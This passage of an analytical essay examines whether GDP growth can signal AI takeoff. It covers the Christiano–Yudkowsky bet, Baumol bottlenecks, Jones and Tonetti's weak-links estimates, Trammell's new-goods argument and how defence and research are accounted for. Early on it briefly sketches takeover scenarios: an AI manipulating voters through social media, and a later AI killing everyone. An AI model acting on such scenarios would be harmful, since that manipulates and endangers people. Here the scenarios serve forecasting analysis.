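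He conceded that restrictions could produce a sudden takeoff in one case. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff might not make anyone safer. He imagined an AI that doubled world output over four years by using Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. A more powerful AI would then arrive and kill everyone. The takeoff would have been slow by Christiano's definition, but the warning provided by that growth would have done no good.

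Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", which he considered very likely, though he worried that it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought growth that high would be hard to achieve, although his view did not rule it out, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. They didn't settle the terms that night. The difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, whereas Christiano could win earlier. Yudkowsky's view predicts ordinary growth until the last moment, so output figures could count against it but could hardly confirm it in time.

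### What each side thought the odds were

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, tried to explain why Yudkowsky would think a slow takeoff far less than 30% likely. His answer was that it requires several things to be true together:

- World output must at some point double in a year, having already doubled over an earlier four-year period.
- AI capable of driving the earlier doubling must be possible before the world ends.
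- That AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years, and nobody may reach superintelligence by another route in that time.
- Researchers must choose to develop it, and people must apply it to a wide range of industries.
- Regulators must allow them to.

A one-word reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, affirmed this account. But a long list of conditions makes an outcome unlikely only if the conditions are fairly independent, and some of these are not. If AI could greatly increase output, companies would have strong reasons to develop and use it, and governments to allow it. Bensinger acknowledged that particular assumptions about AI or society could satisfy several conditions at once, but he thought Yudkowsky would regard those assumptions as unsupported at best.

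Christiano's definition of fast takeoff also requires world output to double in one year, so if everyone dies while the economy is growing at 5%, takeoff is neither slow nor fast. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as output, which would make his scenario fast. Astral Codex Ten says the definition probably works if someone can put a dollar value on whatever AIs make for themselves after wiping out humanity.

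In the discussion that followed, Christiano gave fast takeoff about a 30% chance, and put 10 to 20% on the wilder world that Yudkowsky imagined. Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff 70% on his intuitive understanding of the term, but about 85% on the doubling definition, for the reasons Bensinger had listed. He guessed that Yudkowsky's position was 5% slow, 80% fast and 15% something else.

Christiano later raised his estimate for a fast takeoff to 40 or 50%. Nearly all of the increase was in futures close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, where output might double in five years and then in one. He had not moved towards Yudkowsky's view, since his probability for a sudden leap from an ordinary world had continued to fall and was below 10%.

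### If powerful AI is only a few years away

Anyone who expects AI to be able to double world output within a year by about 2030 should expect a fast takeoff, because there is hardly time for the four-year doubling that a slow takeoff requires first. If the IMF's growth figures for 2025 to 2027 are right and the first one-year doubling starts in January 2029, output would have to grow by 81% in 2028 for takeoff to be slow. If it starts in January 2030, output would have to grow by 37% in each of 2028 and 2029. If it starts in January 2031, output would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030.

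In 2021 Christiano said that if the world had changed beyond recognition by 2025, important assumptions behind his original forecast would have failed. He later said that people mainly found a slow takeoff hard to imagine if they had trouble picturing transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s. He thought the 2030s were more likely.

A slow takeoff might also be hard to recognise while it is happening. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. He suggests that an observer would start to think growth had entered a new phase only at the end of the 7 years. His broader objection to output as a measure is that new capabilities take time to affect the economy.

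*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that takeoff is more likely to be slow if powerful AI arrives soon, while the compute overhang may still be small. A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use for much larger systems. It could grow through advances in chips, a rush of investment or a temporary ban on large training runs.

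This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the post is about how smoothly AI itself improves. If AI output grew tenfold every year, researchers could study a series of improving systems for years before the one-year doubling. Governments that relied on growth figures would have much less time, because the accounts showing 11% growth from AI would come out when the doubling was already under way.

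## How slow sectors hold measured growth down

Christiano's calculation adds human and AI output together as if they were interchangeable, so enough AI output will always double the total. But many things people buy can't easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited free software still needs nurses. If AI makes part of the economy far more productive and leaves the rest much as it was, the rest can limit how far total output rises, and the doublings in Christiano's definition may never happen.

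### The Baumol effect step by step

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in 1967. Suppose an economy produces only software and nursing care. AI makes each programmer far more productive, while a nurse can still look after only a few patients at a time.

1. Software becomes cheap compared with care. Software firms compete and cut their prices, while hospitals have to raise nurses' pay to keep them, without getting any more care per nurse.
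2. People buy more software, but not so much more that it makes up for the lower price. They spend a smaller share of their income on software and a larger share on care.
3. Growth in total output is an average weighted by those shares, so care counts for more every year.
4. Total growth drifts towards the growth rate of care, even if software keeps improving as fast as ever.

This happened to farming, and it seems to be happening to manufacturing. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) concludes that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

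Whether the second step happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. If software gets 1% cheaper relative to care and people buy 0.5% more of it relative to care, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the good that becomes cheaper takes a shrinking share of spending. When it is above 1, buyers switch to that good so much that its share grows, and the Baumol effect runs in reverse.

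### A ceiling on total output

Economists often represent this with a formula in which the elasticity, σ, is constant:

Y = [wFʳ + (1 − w)Sʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, F is the output of the fast sector and S is the output of the slow sector. All three equal 1 at the start, when the fast sector's share of spending is w. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

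Y = 1 / (w/F + (1 − w)/S)

Suppose the fast sector starts with 30% of spending and the slow sector's output never changes. If fast output rises tenfold, Y is 1 / (0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37, so total output is 37% higher. As fast output grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, so the fast sector can't raise total output by more than 43%.

This happens because the fast good's relative price falls by a larger factor than its output rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, people will buy ten times as much of the fast good, relative to the slow one, only if its relative price falls to a hundredth of what it was. Their relative spending on it then falls to a tenth. The fast sector's share of spending drops from 30% to about 4%, so another tenfold rise in its output adds little to measured growth.

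The table shows what happens if fast output doubles every year.

| Year | Fast output | Total output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.18 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.36 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.39 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.43 | 0.04% |

In this example, growth in each year happens to equal the fast sector's share of spending at the end of that year. Total output rises 39% in the first four years and never doubles, so takeoff is neither slow nor fast by Christiano's definition, even though the fast sector's output grows a thousandfold in a decade. If the slow sector's output grew by 2% a year instead of standing still, total output would rise by about 50% in the first four years, and growth would then settle towards 2%.

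The ceiling limits how much total output can rise, but not how quickly. If output in the fast sectors rose tenfold within a year, total output would grow 37% that year, above Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth, and then almost stop growing.

### How large the fast sector has to be

With an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in the slow sector, total output can double only if the fast sector starts with at least half of all spending. If it starts with 60%, its output must rise sixfold for total output to double in a year.

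For other elasticities below 1, the highest that total output can go is:

Maximum Y = [1/(1 − w)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

The middle columns below keep the fast sector's initial share at 30%.

| Elasticity | Total output after a tenfold rise in fast output | Total output if fast output is unlimited | Fast sector's share of spending after the tenfold rise | Initial share needed for total output ever to double |
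|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.63 | 2.30 | 14% | 26% |
| 1 | 2.00 | No limit | 30% | Any |
| 2 | 2.72 | No limit | 58% | Any |

With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold rise multiplies total output by about 2.7, and the fast sector ends up with more than half of spending. Total output has no ceiling in this case, because people are willing to consume mostly the fast good. The results are just as sensitive to the elasticity when it is below 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7, a change well within the range economists argue about, makes a previously impossible doubling of output possible.

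A slow takeoff that ends in a one-year doubling is harder to reach because output has to rise fourfold, doubling over four years and then doubling again. If the slow sector's output stays fixed, the fast sector would need to start with 75% of spending when the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.5, and 96% when it is 0.3.

Holding the slow sector fixed is a strong assumption, however. If software needs almost no workers, the people who used to write it can do something else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at the AI forecasting group Epoch, allows for this. Suppose the 30% of workers and equipment that the fast sector no longer needs all move to the slow sector and are as productive as those already there. Slow output rises by 43%, and the ceiling on total output rises from 1.43 to 2.04, just enough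 for the economy to double once. Programmers would need time to retrain as nurses, though, so the doubling would probably take much longer than four years.

### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the same reasoning to individual tasks instead of whole sectors. In their model, machines take over more tasks over time, but the tasks that still need people act as bottlenecks. Growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

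One of them, Charles Jones, has since tried to quantify the bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how much of past US growth came from automation and what would follow if it continued. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and they call the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

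The study used official statistics on output, workers, equipment and incomes for US private business from 1950 to 2023, and for several industries over shorter periods. No agency records what fraction of tasks is automated, so the study used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

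From these figures, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at automated tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Switching a task from a worker to a machine brings no gain at first, since firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If automation had stopped in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

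That supports the idea of weak links, because better machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stop adding much. But the estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true pace of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe their paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

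They also apply the ceiling formula to AI. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If AI did all the work of today's software industry at no cost and without limit, output would rise by less than 1%. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, output would rise by less than a fifth. They take such work to be a third of output. This calculation holds everything else fixed, so the millions of office workers whose work AI takes over do not move to other jobs. If those workers and their share of the equipment moved smoothly into the remaining tasks, the gain would be nearly 80%.

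The result depends heavily on the elasticity of 0.3. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, and the same cognitive automation raised output by 50%. They lowered the elasticity to 0.3 in March. Most estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy fall below 1, and a survey of those estimates found an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, since the economy-wide estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

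Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computer equipment has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity is below 1, an input's share should fall as the input becomes abundant. The share hasn't always fallen, since it rose from 3.7% during the late 1990s, and these figures don't show whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.7.

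### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds itself up. Machines help produce new ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. Workers move to the tasks that remain. Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do every task, some tasks (3% in one setting) always need people, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

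In this simulation, if machines keep improving at the pace seen across US private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at 2% growth. The three versions of the simulation are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but falls to a low rate, set by how fast people improve, if some tasks always need people. Growth figures from the 2080s would therefore provide almost no evidence about which version was correct.

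The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth per person starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth passes every threshold in the definitions. Jones and Tonetti used a simplified equation in January to explain such explosions. In that equation, the feedback in this simulation corresponds to a b of about 1 in the formula for accelerating growth, which gives a slow takeoff.

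The two simulations are meant as extremes, with the real path somewhere between them. I would not rely on the exact figures, which changed between January and March. In the January version, the ordinary simulation gave a gain of 19% by 2060, and growth eventually exploded even if people kept a shrinking share of tasks. In the March version, the gain was 13% and growth never quite exploded. The January version also tested a single 25% improvement in research productivity, which raised the gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%.

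Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a still faster scenario from Jones's work, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones assumes.

### Which slow sectors would last

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still be doing for several decades, such as sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These jobs are slow to automate for different reasons, some of which a very capable AI would overcome more easily than others.

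Rewiring an old building is slow for technical reasons, since every wall is different and robots are still clumsy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it possible that physical work will need far more computing power and data than office work, which could spread automation over a long period. Even a ten-thousandfold rise in output, spread over 80 years, would be only about 12% growth a year. But they doubt that the gap between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation could exceed 30 or 40 years, given how fast computing power and software have improved. They also point out that the last tasks are worth the most, because automating them removes the last bottleneck. If AI took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow for decades and then extremely fast. More capable AI removes technical obstacles more directly than other kinds, since an AI that could design good robots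 could help overcome them.

Physical limits remain, but most are distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Even without any gain in efficiency, these limits would allow output to grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% growth. The more immediate physical constraint is how fast power stations and factories can be built. China, the best recent example of fast growth, has grown about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its peak, which is half the 30% rate of explosive growth.

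Laws can keep a sector slow no matter what machines can do. A country might require human supervision of AI in courtrooms or hospitals. Yudkowsky thought that such rules would hold output near its old trend until the end. Erdil and Besiroglu think the incentives to abandon them are too strong. Rules against a technology that could multiply output would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, which Erdil and Besiroglu compare to nuclear arms control, where success has been imperfect. Britain tried to stop its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers got both out and Parliament gave up the restrictions.

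Their examples suggest that a law can delay growth more easily than prevent it. But a delay could last long enough to matter, since the growth definitions may be in use for only a few decades. People may also have good reasons to keep such laws. If AI systems are unreliable or untrustworthy, firms and governments will want humans to make important decisions, and those decisions will become a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if a quarter of tasks stayed with people for this reason, and the elasticity were about a third, explosive growth might well not happen.

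A preference for human service is the hardest of these causes to remove, because more capable AI can't satisfy a buyer who wants a person and not only the result. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, but spectators still pay to watch people play. Parents may want a human teacher for their children even if a machine teaches better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on humans for 5 to 10% of current tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, that would still let output rise more than a thousandfold as workers moved into the human-only tasks. Their pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks and an elasticity of a third, allows an eightfold rise, or only a twofold rise if workers stayed where they were.

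They also raise the possibility that AI systems might one day own property and spend money. Human tastes would then no longer set every price, and an economy of machines buying from machines could grow without any human services.

### If machines can do every task

All the ceilings above apply only while some slow work remains. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed slow sector, total output can rise at most tenfold if that sector starts with 10% of spending, and a hundredfold if it starts with 1%. Jones and Tonetti accept that there is no ceiling once no slow work is left, and their own growth explosions happen after machines have taken over the last weak links.

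Erdil and Besiroglu's case for accelerating growth starts with labour. A firm can use its profits to buy more machines, but a society can't quickly produce more people. If AI can do everything a worker can, output can pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. Some of them do research, which makes the others more productive. Good ideas become harder to find over time, but growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by about 60% or more.

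They then show that growth could be explosive even if technology stood still. Using 2023 prices and a mid-range guess about how much computation a human brain does, they put the cost of hardware and electricity for one AI worker at about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests around 20% of its output, an ordinary rate. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes little wear and tear. If a third or so of the equipment wore out every year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output for the same growth. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though computing keeps getting cheaper.

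AI that could not do every task might still cause a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over 90% of tasks within ten years and workers moved to the rest, output could rise about 32-fold, or more than 40% a year, even with an elasticity of a third. This assumes an effectively unlimited supply of AI labour. They note that if AI only added nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They also estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

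After reviewing nine objections, they conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work. They think a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low, but that high confidence isn't justified either, because the economic models have never been tested in conditions close to these.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement to the two groups' views on weak links, the slow tasks that limit total output. Suppose that tasks worth 5% of output always need people and their output stays fixed, while AI does everything else without limit. Total output then rises to 3.6 times its original level if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, 20 times if it is 0.5, and about 1,100 times if it is 0.7. Economists have no direct evidence about how an economy would behave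 with 95% of its work done at no cost, so estimates of the elasticity have to come from much smaller changes in the past.

### What the ceiling leaves unknown

Even if Jones and Tonetti are entirely right, they have shown only that total output would grow slowly. Individual industries could still improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti's own figures show the computer industry's TFP growing 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, so each unit of labour and capital produced nearly fifty times as much by the end. The share of income going to computer equipment fell because computers became abundant, even as they kept improving. Coey (2025) similarly argues that stagnant overall growth is consistent with AI radically changing broad parts of the economy and greatly raising living standards.

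The sectors that hold growth down may also not be the ones that make AI dangerous. Erdil and Besiroglu write that human tastes could hold output down while military strength, energy use or chip production grew explosively. For example, a government could build drones even if its citizens still wanted human therapists. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because strengthening one link in a chain achieves little if the others stay weak, but breaking one can ruin the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

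Economists also cannot use total output to work out how capable the fast sector has become. In the example with a 30% fast sector and an elasticity of 0.5, a 21-fold rise in fast output brings total output to 1.40 times its starting level, and a 71-fold rise brings it to 1.42 times. A 1.5% error in the national accounts would be enough to confuse the two cases.

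## What growth statistics record badly: new goods, research and defence

The ceilings in the last section depend on sectors that machines can't speed up. Even without such sectors, measured growth can stay low if AI leads people to make new things instead of more of the old ones. It can also stay low because national accountants have no good way to record some of the activities that AI might change most, including defence and research.

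### When growth tracks wellbeing

According to Trammell, real growth, which weights goods by spending, tracks how well off people are if everyone has the same tastes and people split their budgets among goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Economists call such tastes common and homothetic. Under these conditions, 1% growth leaves people as well off as if they had 1% more of everything, and the order in which goods improve doesn't affect the total.

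Neither condition holds in practice. People's tastes differ, and the very rich spend a smaller share of their budgets on basic calories than starving people do. Without these conditions, an invention that makes everyone better off can lower measured growth.

Trammell shows this with an economy that at first produces only food, an example he and Charles Jones also use in *When GDP Misleads* (2026). Food output grows by 5% a year, so total growth is 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so as food becomes plentiful, an extra meal is worth less and less compared with an extra concert, and people spend more of their money on concerts. Total growth is 3% when concerts take half of all spending and 1.4% when they take 90%, and it keeps falling towards 1%.

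People in this economy have the same amount of food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music. But measured output ends up far lower than it would have been without the quartets. Over a century, 5% growth multiplies output by 131, while 1% growth multiplies it by 2.7.

If the quartets then disband, measured output falls further. People now eat the same food as they would if nobody had invented the quartet, but their measured output is lower because quartets were introduced and then disappeared. This happens even though the statisticians recorded every meal and every concert at the right price.

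### Growth when AI can make everything

Economists usually invoke the Baumol effect when some existing service needs human workers, but in Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, growth falls even though AI automates the production of every good. The economy begins with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. AI then makes a second good possible, which people never tire of. For 14 years, the capacity to make either good grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the new capacity into the second, which ends up with 66/67 of spending.

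After that, the capacity to make the first good grows by 100% a year, while the capacity to make the second stops growing. Total growth is 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year, which is less than before AI arrived. If the second good had never existed, growth would have been 100%.

Trammell did not think this was a strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. If AI only helped people do what they would have done anyway, but faster, growth would rise. His result requires AI to change which goods people make, and the new goods to improve much more slowly than the old ones. The new goods could instead improve faster, which would raise growth further.

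He gives two reasons why new goods might slow growth. Researchers who work on more goods have less time for each. If all of them together can raise one good's productivity by 5% a year, they can raise the productivity of five goods by 1% a year each. Firms also learn by producing, and they make few units of a good while it is still expensive. But some recent inventions have improved very quickly, such as semiconductors, which have improved far faster than musical performance.

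The 2026 essay goes further, with a model in which the economy's productivity at making each good eventually becomes unlimited. Goods become free one after another. People take as much as they like of the goods that are already free, and spend their whole budget on goods that are less than a year from becoming free. For a good that is i years away:

share of spending = −4i ln i

growth rate = −1/(i ln i)

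Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good, so the total is always 4, or 400% a year.

| Time until the good is free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average = 1) | Growth per year | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 4 |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 4 |
| 0.1 years | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 4 |
| 0.01 years | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 4 |

In the last weeks before a good becomes free, its output grows faster and faster, but its weight in the total shrinks in exact proportion. The 400% only reflects the choice of a year as the unit of time. If people bought goods that were up to a century from becoming free, the same model would give steady growth of 4% a year, and the total would look normal to an economist. The exact balance depends on the tastes and productivity paths that Trammell chose, so the model shows that such a world is possible,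 but not that it is likely.

### Trammell's odds

The case for very fast growth is that machines able to do all the work can build more machines. If each robot can build A robots a year and the economy devotes a share s of its output to building them, the number of robots grows at rate sA. Octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, so Trammell thinks the physical limit on A is extremely high. This suggests growth about a million to ten million times faster than today's.

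He treats that as a natural central case for a fully automated world, but he is so unsure that the middle half of his range for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. That leaves a quarter of the probability below ten times. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds growth down before it has risen more than tenfold. His examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. The chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate is therefore:

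1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

On this estimate, the world economy has a 50% chance of never passing Davidson's 30% threshold. Goods in fixed supply account for two-thirds of that chance. The remaining third covers the new goods argument, slow adoption, regulation and everything else that might hold back a fully automated economy. The numbers are guesses, and Trammell says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them.

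A government could remove some of these bottlenecks by banning the goods and services that cause them. If nobody could legally rent a beach or pay for human company, people would spend their money on goods that robots can make more of, and measured growth would rise sharply. Trammell points out that the ban would leave people worse off.

### Old prices or new ones

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, notes that US real output has grown about sixfold since 1960. But he guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of his laptop, or of a smartphone with maps of the whole country, would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have made it at all.

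He explains that the answer depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Suppose people buy three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it and still three of apples. At the old prices, output has risen from $6 to $18, or threefold. At the new prices, it has risen from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%. In 1996 the United States adopted chaining, in which statisticians compare each year with the one before and link the results. For each comparison they take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, here 3 and 1.36, which gives a rise of about 102%.

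Wentworth concluded that over long periods real output mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He had previously taken the smoothness of past growth as fairly strong evidence against a sudden AI takeoff, but now thought it was almost no evidence. Chaining weakens this conclusion a little because, as he acknowledged, a boom in one industry can raise chained growth for a few years before the industry's prices fall far enough to reduce its weight.

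A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* defended the standard method, arguing that cheap goods get little weight because one more unit is worth little to buyers, and that this is the right way to judge small changes over short periods. The commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058, which nobody can produce at any price until that year. Its cost will then drop suddenly, but nobody would call that a revolution.

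Wentworth accepted that old prices are a poor guide to value, but still thought that output at 1960 prices shows how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagreed when a reader put this to him. He argued that if someone found a very cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, output at this year's prices might rise enormously without the world looking strange. In the 2026 essay, he imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Output at the old price of juice would be huge, but people on the beach would just have free orange juice.

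Measuring output at old prices would also make the growth definitions far too easy to satisfy. By Wentworth's rough figures, the transistors on one modern chip would have been worth billions of dollars in 1960. At 1960 prices, transistors alone would have pushed the world economy past the definitions' thresholds decades ago.

### Defence and research, recorded at cost

Most government services have no market price. *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, explains that the BEA follows the System of National Accounts and values these services by adding up pay, purchases, and wear on buildings and equipment. In 2012 these costs were $1,556 billion, $1,005 billion and $433 billion respectively. A private firm's output can be worth more than it cost, but the accounts set this difference to zero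 for government services.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) generally estimates the real output of government services from their real inputs, which assumes that productivity never changes. For military staff, it uses the number of people employed. It would prefer to count the services themselves, such as fires put out or patients treated, but it describes national defence as hard to quantify "even in theory".

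Suppose a military unit of 1,000 people costs $300 million a year to run and looks for weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. The table shows what BEA's method would record after various changes, if pay and prices stay the same.

| Change | Weaknesses found | Recorded real output |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the unit ten times more effective, with the same staff and budget | Ten times as many | Unchanged |
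| AI lets it do its old job with a tenth of the staff and budget | The same number | Down 90% |
| It doubles its staff and budget but achieves nothing more | The same number | Doubles |

BEA values many weapons purchases by multiplying the number delivered by the price paid, and it builds price indexes from the same data. If the price of a drone falls from $1 million to $100,000 and the military buys ten times as many, real purchases rise tenfold. Cheaper hardware can therefore raise measured output, but better planning or hacking by the same staff does not.

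Accountants also use costs to value research that a firm does for itself, because the firm never sells it. According to SSTI, a US organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, for many years the official US accounts treated private research as a cost of production and left it out of GDP. They now count it as investment.

To work out how much real research this spending represents, accountants need a price for research. They usually measure price changes by comparing the same product in different months, but every research project is different. In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the US price index for research and development rose by about 3.7% between 2024 and 2025. If a laboratory increased its spending by 10% over that period, dividing by this index would give a rise of about 6% in real research, whatever the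 laboratory discovered.

An index based only on the cost of researchers and equipment would miss any rise in research productivity. A BEA paper, *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*, tries to correct for this by adding an estimate of productivity growth. It uses a measure for the whole economy because there is very little evidence about research itself and informed opinions vary widely. If economy-wide productivity grew by 1%, a laboratory that made ten times as many discoveries with the same resources would appear to have done about 1% more research.

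*Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) notes that investment figures don't capture the real value of Covid vaccines, which helped the world economy return to normal, or how extraordinarily fast researchers developed them.

If a discovery leads to a better product, output may rise later, when people buy it. If a government uses the discovery only for weapons, or a laboratory uses it only for more research, it might never add much to output.

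Even perfect records of defence and research would not necessarily raise measured growth by much. The unit with a $300 million budget accounts for 0.001% of spending in a $30 trillion economy. If statisticians counted its tenfold improvement in full at the old prices, growth that year would be less than 0.01 percentage points higher. If a country's whole military accounted for 3% of spending and became ten times more effective over a decade, growth would be about 0.8 points higher each year. Such an improvement could completely change the balance of power while growth stayed far below 30%.

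### Free and internal software

When software is free, spending on it is a poor guide to how much people value it. If a family replaces a $50-a-week tutor with a free AI tutor, recorded output falls by $50 a week, even if the child gets more lessons. Advertising often pays for free software, but growth statistics count it as a cost to the advertisers, not as a service to the user.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested a more extreme case, a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. The pill would add a great deal to measured growth if it were expensive at first and gradually became cheaper, but little if it were very cheap from the start. A very cheap pill could also put much of the healthcare industry out of business, so measured growth might even be negative.

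The GDP-B project ("B" stands for benefits) tries to measure the missing benefits by asking people how much they would want to be paid to go without particular products, especially free software. *GDP-B* (Nguyen 2025) describes the project as an attempt to measure consumer welfare directly, using a basket of digital goods. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would fully solve the usual problem with new goods, as long as people's tastes met his two conditions.

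The benefits of free goods would have to be huge to affect whether growth meets the definitions. Suppose 100 million Americans would each want $20 a month to give up a free AI assistant. That comes to $24 billion a year, or 0.08% of a $30 trillion economy. For free goods alone to raise growth from 3% to 30%, their benefits would have to rise by about $8 trillion in the first year.

Software that a firm writes for its own use raises a similar problem, because accountants record it as investment, valued at what it cost to make. Suppose a bank's programmers spend $10 million a year on internal software, and AI lets the bank produce the same software for $1 million. Recorded investment falls by $9 million. If the price index follows the cost of programmers and computers, real investment also falls by 90%, although the bank has the same software. The savings raise measured output only if the bank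 or its former programmers use the freed money and time to produce something else.

### What better measurement could fix

The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) says the latest version of the international standard takes account of digitalisation. A United Nations paper on the changes says that treating data as an asset that firms produce could significantly affect GDP. Another change makes valuation at cost more consistent for government services and for things that firms make for their own use. But valuing more activities at cost would not show whether AI had made them more effective.

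Counting an activity that the accounts used to leave out mostly raises the level of GDP, and affects growth only if the activity grows at a different rate from the rest of the economy. If the missing activity were worth 2% of output and grew by 30% a year, including it would raise a growth rate of 3% to about 3.5%. According to published minutes, advisers to the UK Statistics Authority discussed another such change in April 2025, adding an estimated return on public assets to the value of government services. They asked for more detail on how this might affect GDP.

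Counting services directly would reveal more about changes in productivity. Britain's statisticians already use caseloads to measure some government output, and their *Improvements to the volume output of education in the National Accounts* (June 2025) announced a better method for schools and other non-market education. Such counts can mislead, since a fire service that prevents more fires has fewer to put out. They are even harder to use for defence, because a military's value depends on what rivals have. If every country's forces became ten times more effective, people might be no safer.

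Trammell thinks better measurement could in principle fix most of the common complaints about GDP, such as its omission of free software, home cooking and the weather, because researchers can estimate what people would pay for each. It could not fix the problem with the string quartets, which arose even though the data were perfect. Unless people have common, homothetic tastes, he argues, these improvements are attempts to measure "a quantity that does not exist", and he prefers to choose a separate measure for each question.

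## The delay between a new capability and higher output

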